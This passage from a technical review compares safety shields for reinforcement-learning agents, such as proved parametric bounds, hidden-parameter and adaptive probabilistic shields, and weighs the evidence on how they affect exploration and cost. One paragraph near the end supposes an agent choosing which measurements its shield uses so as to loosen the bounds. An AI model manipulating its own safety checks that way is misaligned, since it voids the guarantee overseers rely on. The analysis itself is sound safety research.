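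Several of the results are hard to attribute to filtering at deployment. In the navigation tasks, SCARED's mean cost is 3 or 4 after the first episodes, and the average budget is 30. Unless the critics badly overestimate cost, most actions fit the budget, so the shield rarely changes the policy's actions. This would also explain why the number of candidates makes no difference there. Yet the shielded agent gets 36% more total return in Point and has a higher cost at the start. These differences look more like the result of a different policy than of filtering the same one.

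On the grid, the largest gain comes at a budget near 1, where SCARED collects little reward. If SCARED fails there because it is too cautious, a shield can't help much, since waiting in place has a low predicted cost and the shield won't discourage it. Blocking a hazardous move might still send the robot along a safer route to the goal, so filtering could account for some of the gain.

The velocity results are the most puzzling. Under the hard rule, cost falls as the number of candidates falls, and a single candidate is equivalent to no shield. If the trend continued below four candidates, switching the shield off would lower cost further, though it could reverse instead. Even so, this pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that the filter produced the 81% fall in HalfCheetah's cost and the 74% fall in Ant's.

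Comparing the jointly trained network with its shield on and off would separate the effect of filtering from that of training. Kwon and colleagues report a run without the barrier only for SafeDarkRoom, and they don't specify whether it used the same weights. If they retrained the network, the comparison again mixes the two effects. Their run of A-Lag with the multiplier held at zero separated them more cleanly, and most of A-Lag's difference from Safe AD in Ant came from training. The same could be true of Q-Barrier. The error bands on its curves don't rule this out, because they show variation among test tasks, not among separately trained networks.

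Even a shield-off run in SafeDarkRoom would need careful interpretation, because the shield is also active while the agent collects training data. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) cautions that an agent trained behind a safety filter may come to depend on it and do worse without it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the same risk, along with the opposite one, that an agent given the filter only at deployment may never learn to act safely itself. If the SafeDarkRoom agent learned to rely on the shield to avoid hazards, switching the shield off would overstate how much filtering would have helped SCARED.

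Training behind the shield could also explain SCARED's extra timidity. SCARED's multiplier rises when the worst recorded episode goes over budget. If the shield prevents some of those overruns during training, the multiplier stays lower and pushes the policy less strongly to avoid risk. The shield would then make the policy bolder through its effect on training. This can't have happened in the continuous tasks, where Kwon and colleagues sampled candidates only at deployment.

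Two further runs would separate these effects. One would add a separately trained critic and shield to the original SCARED. The other would use the jointly trained network with no shield in training or deployment. The published comparison supports the narrower claim that joint training and shielding together give a better balance of return and cost than SCARED in most of these tasks.

### Shielded actions in the agent's context

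An in-context agent learns from its record of past actions, so a shield that changes an action also changes what the agent learns from later. Kwon and colleagues' notation implies that the context holds the action the agent *executed*, along with the reward and cost that followed.

Recording the proposed action in the context instead of the executed one would give the agent false evidence. Suppose the policy proposes going left onto a hazard, the shield sends the robot right instead, and nothing bad happens. The context would then pair "left" with zero cost, and in the next episode the agent would have reason to think that left is safe. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar point about critics, which should train on executed actions so that they don't attribute an outcome to an action that never happened.

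Recording the executed action also has a drawback, because the context then doesn't show that the policy chose to go left or that the shield intervened. Without a collision at that cell, the agent gets no direct evidence of the hazard and may propose the same move in every later episode. The shield then has to block the move each time, and the soft shield will sometimes let it through. The robot could therefore still make this mistake late in the deployment, whereas an unshielded robot would make it once and then have the collision in its context.

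A related problem arises when the weights are still changing. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), a hard intervention makes the executed action independent of the policy, and the agent learns little about how to avoid the next intervention. Different unsafe proposals can lead to the same safe action. With the soft shield, the policy's probabilities still affect the choice, but a single executed action doesn't show how much the shield altered them.

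Shielded histories may also fall outside the policy's training distribution. In the continuous tasks, the policy trained on histories of its own unfiltered behaviour, but at deployment its context contains histories that the shield has altered. This difference grows as the shield intervenes more often, and it accumulates over the episodes of a deployment. In SafeDarkRoom, the training histories include the shield's interventions, so the mismatch should be smaller.

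The shield also influences the policy indirectly through the remaining budget. When the shield prevents a collision, the policy's input shows more budget left than it otherwise would, and SCARED trains the policy to act more boldly when more budget remains. The policy may therefore incur later in the episode some of the cost that the shield prevented earlier.

One remedy would be to record the shield's intervention in the context, for example as the margin of the action the policy would have chosen without the shield. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a version of this idea for agents that are still training, in which the learning signal includes the size of the filter's corrections so that the policy learns to propose safe actions directly. An in-context agent trained with such a record could infer a hazard from a blocked move without hitting it, though it would also inherit the critics'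 mistakes.

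## Shields that adjust to the environment

The Q-Barrier shield uses a learned encoder to process the agent's history, so it is hard to tell what the shield has learned about a task or how much that loosens the shield's restrictions. Other shields explicitly estimate an unknown property of the environment, such as the slope of a track or the friction of a floor, and allow more actions as the estimate improves.

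### Tightening a proved bound

In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an expert writes a safety model that contains unknown quantities. Before training, the expert proves that the shield is safe whenever those quantities lie within its current bounds. At run time, measurements tighten the bounds.

One example is a train that must stop before the end of a station. It approaches at 30 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, but the slope of the track may weaken its braking by up to 2.5. In the worst case the train slows at only 1.5 and needs 30²/(2 × 1.5) = 300 metres to stop, so the shield makes it brake from about that distance. If measurements show that the slope weakens the braking by at most 0.5, the stopping distance falls to 129 metres and the train can keep its speed for longer.

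The measurements are noisy, so the shield averages them. Let f(x) be the effect of the slope at position x, and ω_i the value measured at an earlier position x_i. With probability at least 1 − ε,

f(x) ≤ Σ_i λ_i(ω_i + k|x − x_i|) + σ z_ε √(Σ_i λ_i²)

The weights λ_i add up to 1, k is the most the effect can change per metre, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A noise value exceeds z_ε standard deviations with probability ε, so z_ε is about 5.6 for ε = 10⁻⁸. If σ is 1, a single measurement needs a margin of 5.6, which usually doesn't help when the worst case is already known to be 2.5. Averaging 20 measurements reduces the margin to about 1.25.

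Every such bound has a chance ε of being wrong, and a wrong bound could let the train overshoot. The user therefore limits the total probability of failure in each episode (10⁻⁷ in the meta-learning experiments), and each new bound adds ε to the total. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the shield can compute ten bounds from measurements before it reaches the limit.

Feng and colleagues call this allowance a safety budget, but unlike the cost budget δ, it limits the probability of any unsafe event. They prove that the whole episode is safe with probability at least 1 minus the allowance if the real environment fits the model. The guarantee is equally strong from the first episode to the last. Over 10,000 episodes, the chance of even one unsafe state is at most 0.001.

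### Returns with fixed and adaptive shields

In the meta-learning experiments, each episode takes place in a new environment. The train gets a new slope profile. A robot has to cross a river at night by a bridge at an unknown position, and it can detect the bridge only from within 5 metres with its lamp on. An aircraft meets an intruder that may or may not follow collision-avoidance rules, and the aircraft can take a gentler path if it finds out that the intruder follows them.

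The bounds and the allowance reset at the start of each episode, and the agent receives both as inputs. It learns how to act and when to use the allowance. Feng and colleagues compared this agent with an unshielded agent and with one behind a fixed shield, whose bounds never tighten. The figures are means over three random seeds.

| Task | Test return: unshielded, fixed shield, adaptive shield | Unshielded crashes in training | Unshielded crashes at test |
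|---|---|---|---|
| Train, irregular track | 10.0, 5.8, 9.1 | 102.7 | 0 |
| Train, smooth track | 9.5, 5.8, 9.1 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
| River | 3.9, −5.0, 4.2 | 325.7 | 0.7 |
| Aircraft | 6.7, 4.5, 6.6 | 987.0 | 25.0 |

Neither kind of shield allowed a crash in training or at test. The agent behind the fixed shield also received the inferred bounds as inputs, but only the adaptive shield used them to decide which actions to allow. The difference in return therefore comes from the adaptive shield allowing more actions. Feng and colleagues don't report how often either shield overrode the agent, but the returns provide an indirect measure. Tightening the bounds recovered 79% of the return lost to the fixed shield on the irregular track, 89% on the smooth track and 95% in the aircraft task.

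The river result is the clearest case of a shield that prevents learning. The fixed shield never lets the robot cross because the information about the bridge is never certain enough. The return of −5.0 is what a robot gets by staying on its own side with its lamp off for all 50 steps, at −0.1 per step. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and walk along the bank until it detected the bridge.

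A shield that learns can still be nearly as restrictive as a fixed one if it uses its measurements badly. On the smooth track, where the sensor was very noisy, computing a new bound at every step gave a return of only 6.4, while averaging 20 steps of measurements first gave 8.7. On the irregular track, where old measurements become outdated quickly, computing a new bound at every step did better, with a return of 9.6 compared with 8.5 for averaging. The learned schedule reached 9.1 on both tracks.

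A larger allowance also makes the shield more permissive. In the aircraft task, increasing it from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹ raised the return from 6.0 to 10.1 with no crashes, although part of that gain is a bonus for identifying a compliant intruder. On the smooth track, the same change raised the return from 8.6 to 10.2, but the train crashed 124 times during training. The 400,000 training steps contain at least 4,000 episodes, so the train crashed in at most about 3% of them, within the 10% that the user accepted.

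### Inferring friction and mass from movement

Writing and proving a safety model takes expertise. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of this work with learned predictions. Gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction differ between episodes, and the paper's robots, Point and Car, can't observe any of them.

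A *function encoder* predicts the next state as a weighted sum of basis functions, which are small networks trained in advance:

ŝ_{t+1} = b_1 g_1(s_t, a_t) + … + b_k g_k(s_t, a_t)

The basis functions g_i stay fixed. As the robot moves, a least-squares fit to its recent transitions updates the coefficients b_i, which then describe the current dynamics. The policy also takes these coefficients as inputs, so it can adapt without changing its weights. This fits the definition of in-context reinforcement learning, although the policy receives the context as a few coefficients instead of a full history.

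The shield works as follows:

1. If the robot is far enough from any hazard that one step cannot cause a violation, execute the policy's action.
2. Otherwise, sample several actions from the policy and predict the next state for each.
3. Work out how far each predicted state is from being unsafe, and subtract a margin for prediction error.
4. Choose at random among the highest-scoring safe actions. If no action has a positive score, take the one with the highest.

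The margin comes from *conformal prediction*, which ranks past errors to set a bound on the next one. In the basic version, with a failure probability of 2% and 99 past errors, the bound is the 98th smallest error. If the robot's predictions improve, the margin shrinks and more actions pass. For example, an action predicted to leave the robot 0.15 metres from a hazard fails if the margin is 0.2 metres and passes if it is 0.1.

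The start of an episode is harder because no method can calibrate to a new environment before it has data from that environment. The basic version needs at least 49 past errors to give any finite bound at 2%, and errors from earlier episodes may come from a robot with different friction. Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version that adjusts its threshold as errors arrive, so the minimum of 49 doesn't necessarily apply to their shield.

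Their theorem doesn't cover those early steps. It limits the long-run share of unsafe steps to

δ_f + ε̄(1 − δ_f)

where δ_f is the failure probability of the error bound and ε̄, between 0 and 1, accounts for steps where the shield finds no safe action. A long-run average ignores any finite run of violations at the start. Even with ε̄ = 0, a δ_f of 2% would allow 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. With ε̄ = 1 the limit is 100%, which rules out nothing.

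The experiments covered four tasks for each robot, with three random seeds. Test parameters lay outside the training range, and Kwon and colleagues also added obstacles. They combined the shield with a training objective that moves the policy away from actions with high long-term cost. The combination achieved competitive returns and lower cost rates than six safe learning algorithms, even though those algorithms received the true hidden parameters. The shield and the training objective each reduced violations when used alone, but less than the combination did. Testing them separately distinguishes their effects better than the Q-Barrier experiments did.

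Kwon and colleagues report that step 1 failed, and the shield started checking, on about 7% of steps in the circling tasks and up to 29% in the button tasks. The share of actions blocked may be lower, because many of the checked actions may have been safe. The shield can change the robot's behaviour even when the policy's action was safe, because step 4 chooses by safety rather than by the policy's preference. On the checked steps, the policy therefore influences only which candidates the shield considers, while on all other steps it acts freely.

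The plots show average returns and cost rates, so they don't show whether violations cluster in the first steps of an episode, when the coefficients are still inaccurate. The basis functions also needed 1,000 episodes of data from an already trained policy. As with the data for MESA's recovery policy, the reported results don't include any accidents during that collection.

### Comparison evidence from learners on one task

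In the remaining experiments, agents update their weights on a single task. Their training curves show how a shield changes exploration, though they aren't adaptation curves.

Carr and colleagues found in 2022 that a shield can speed up learning and improve final performance. Their agents saw only part of their surroundings and rarely received rewards. The shield kept track of every state the agent might be in and allowed only actions that were safe in all of them. Agents trained with the shield also stayed safe after it was switched off.

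*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* gives a more recent example, which uses a fixed shield computed from a complete model. In the slippery grid, a step on ice has a 10% chance of carrying the agent north or south, possibly into lava. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. The shielded agent reached a high reward early in training and had few violations, while the unshielded agent ended up with a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

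This is a counterexample to the idea that violations come mainly at the start. Even an agent that knows the map well may keep violating the constraint, because the risk can be worth taking. With a discount factor of 0.99, a ten-step detour lowers the value of the goal by about 10%, while a 4% chance of falling into lava lowers the expected reward by only 8%. An agent that maximises discounted reward would therefore take the short route in every episode.

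In a second grid, an adversary patrols the route to the goal. The shield used a worst-case model of the adversary's moves and allowed no risk of capture. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal. The unshielded agent's reward stayed low, and its total number of captures rose steadily because it never learned to avoid the adversary. The curves average five training runs for each setting, and the study doesn't report how many actions the shield blocked.

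### A shield that slows learning when it changes

Both of those shields had a map before learning began. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives its shield only the possible transitions, and the shield estimates their probabilities from the agent's experience. The estimates are intervals, which narrow as the agent collects data. By default, the shield uses the worst case within each interval and allows actions that can keep the agent safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. If no action meets that threshold, it allows those whose probability of keeping the agent safe is within one percentage point of the highest.

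Before any data arrive, almost every action seems unsafe and the shield relies on this fallback. The shield first updates its estimates after 1,000 episodes. In three of the five environments, the agent's reward then dropped, because the new shield allowed very different actions and the policy had learned to act under the old one. The reward recovered as the agent kept learning.

An adaptive shield that lacks the true probabilities can lead to much lower final returns than a shield that has them. In the gravity environment, the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that can pull it in. A shield with the true probabilities gave a return of 19.86, with 4.5% of episodes unsafe. The adaptive shield was about as safe, at 3.9%, but its return was only 8.27. Without a shield, the return was 30.35 and 99.2% of episodes were unsafe. In a choice between two roads, the adaptive shield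 removed a 40.1% risk of an unsafe episode but also lowered the return from 9.57 to 5.12.

The agent loses some return because the shield keeps it from discovering better routes. During training, the agent took a random action 5% of the time, chosen from all actions, including those the shield disallowed. When the experimenters restricted these random actions to allowed ones, the agent usually stopped exploring once it had found one admissible route, and in two environments it missed better routes. A fully enforced shield would therefore have been safer at each step but left the agent with a worse policy.

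Extra caution can make the final policy less safe. In a task about avoiding another aircraft, the agent first found an imperfect route, and repeated visits narrowed the intervals along it. Less familiar routes still had wide intervals and looked riskier under worst-case assumptions, so the shield kept the agent on the familiar route even though a safer one might have existed.

How often the shield was updated also mattered. In a grid where the agent has to get past a predator, updating every 250 episodes gave a final return of −10.74, with 9.7% of episodes unsafe. Updating every 2,000 episodes gave a return of 6.06, with 4.0% unsafe. A plausible reason is that the early shields were based on too little data and confined the agent before it had found the goal. But in another grid, frequent updates gave the higher return (78.71 against 57.93), so no single update interval is reliable across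 environments.

### When shields help and hinder exploration

The shields differ most in what they have to know in advance.

| Shield | Known in advance | Learned from experience | Reported measure of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | Equations of motion, limits on noise and on the unknowns | Bounds on the unknowns | None |
| Hidden-parameter | Which states are unsafe; basis functions from earlier data | Current dynamics | Share of steps checked |
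| Adaptive probabilistic | Which transitions are possible and which states are unsafe | Transition probabilities | How often it uses the fallback |
| Fixed grid shield | Complete model | Nothing | None |

A shield speeds up learning when it blocks risky actions that teach the agent nothing useful. On the slippery grid, falling into the lava ends the episode without a reward, and the agent doesn't need to visit the lava to find the goal. The shield already contains the information that each fall would provide, so the agent can spend those episodes on routes that might succeed.

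The opposite happens when the shield blocks the only known route to the goal, as the fixed shield did at the river, or the only way of finding out that an action is safe. The adaptive probabilistic shield risks the second problem, because it can narrow an interval only if the agent tries the action. If the shield blocks that action, the interval stays wide and the shield keeps blocking it.

The river robot avoids this problem because it can observe the bridge from the bank, and the hidden-parameter shield avoids it because the robot can learn about friction by moving anywhere, including far from hazards. The robot in SafeDarkRoom can't gather the information it needs from safe positions, so a shield there could loosen its restrictions on untried cells only to the extent that hazards follow the same pattern as in training.

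A shield's horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead, also affects whether it blocks the right actions. In the adaptive probabilistic experiments, the two roads were 100 steps long and the danger on one of them was delayed. With a horizon of 75 steps or less, the agent took the dangerous road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, compared with none at a horizon of 100. But a long horizon can make a shield far too strict. In the gravity environment, extending the horizon from 6 to 200 steps lowered the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5% and the return from 24.61 to 1.24.

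The hidden-parameter shield usually predicts only one or two steps ahead because its prediction errors accumulate, so it may miss dangers that arise later. For example, a heavy robot on a slippery floor may need more than two steps to stop. Q-Barrier's critics predict cost to the end of the episode, so they can in principle detect such dangers, but how reliably they do so depends on their training.

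### Which effects need weight updates

The river result should carry over to an agent with fixed weights. After training, the robot adapts to each new river through its inputs, and a shield that never loosened would still keep it from crossing. Blocking useless risks should still help, because an in-context agent has only a few dozen episodes and also spends the early ones searching. However, part of the speed-up in training comes from giving the learning algorithm better data for its weight updates, which a shield added only at deployment can't do.

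The drop in reward after a shield update could also occur with fixed weights, because the policy may have learned to act behind a different shield. But the recovery depended on further weight updates. An in-context agent would recover only if it had learned during training how to respond when its shield changes.

Feng and colleagues' agents have that preparation because they train with bounds that tighten during every episode. When the shield overrides an action, the training data record the action the agent proposed. This would have given Q-Barrier false evidence about hazards, but Feng and colleagues' agents receive the bounds as input. They can therefore learn that, near the station, a command to accelerate results in braking while the bounds are loose and in acceleration once they have tightened.

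Feng and colleagues hide the measured values from the agent and show it only the resulting bounds. An agent that could see its measurements and choose which ones the shield uses could keep only the most favourable, and the bounds would then be wrong far more often than ε. An in-context policy normally reads everything it has observed, so giving it control over the shield's measurements would invalidate the guarantee.

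Whether persistent violations depend on weight updates varies with their cause. The unshielded agent that the adversary kept catching had failed to learn, so its failure is little evidence about a network that has already learned to adapt. An agent that accepts a small risk of lava because the shorter route gives more reward has a flawed objective. If training gave an in-context agent the same objective, it would probably take that risk as readily in its last episode as in its first, and more experience of the task would only make it surer of the route.
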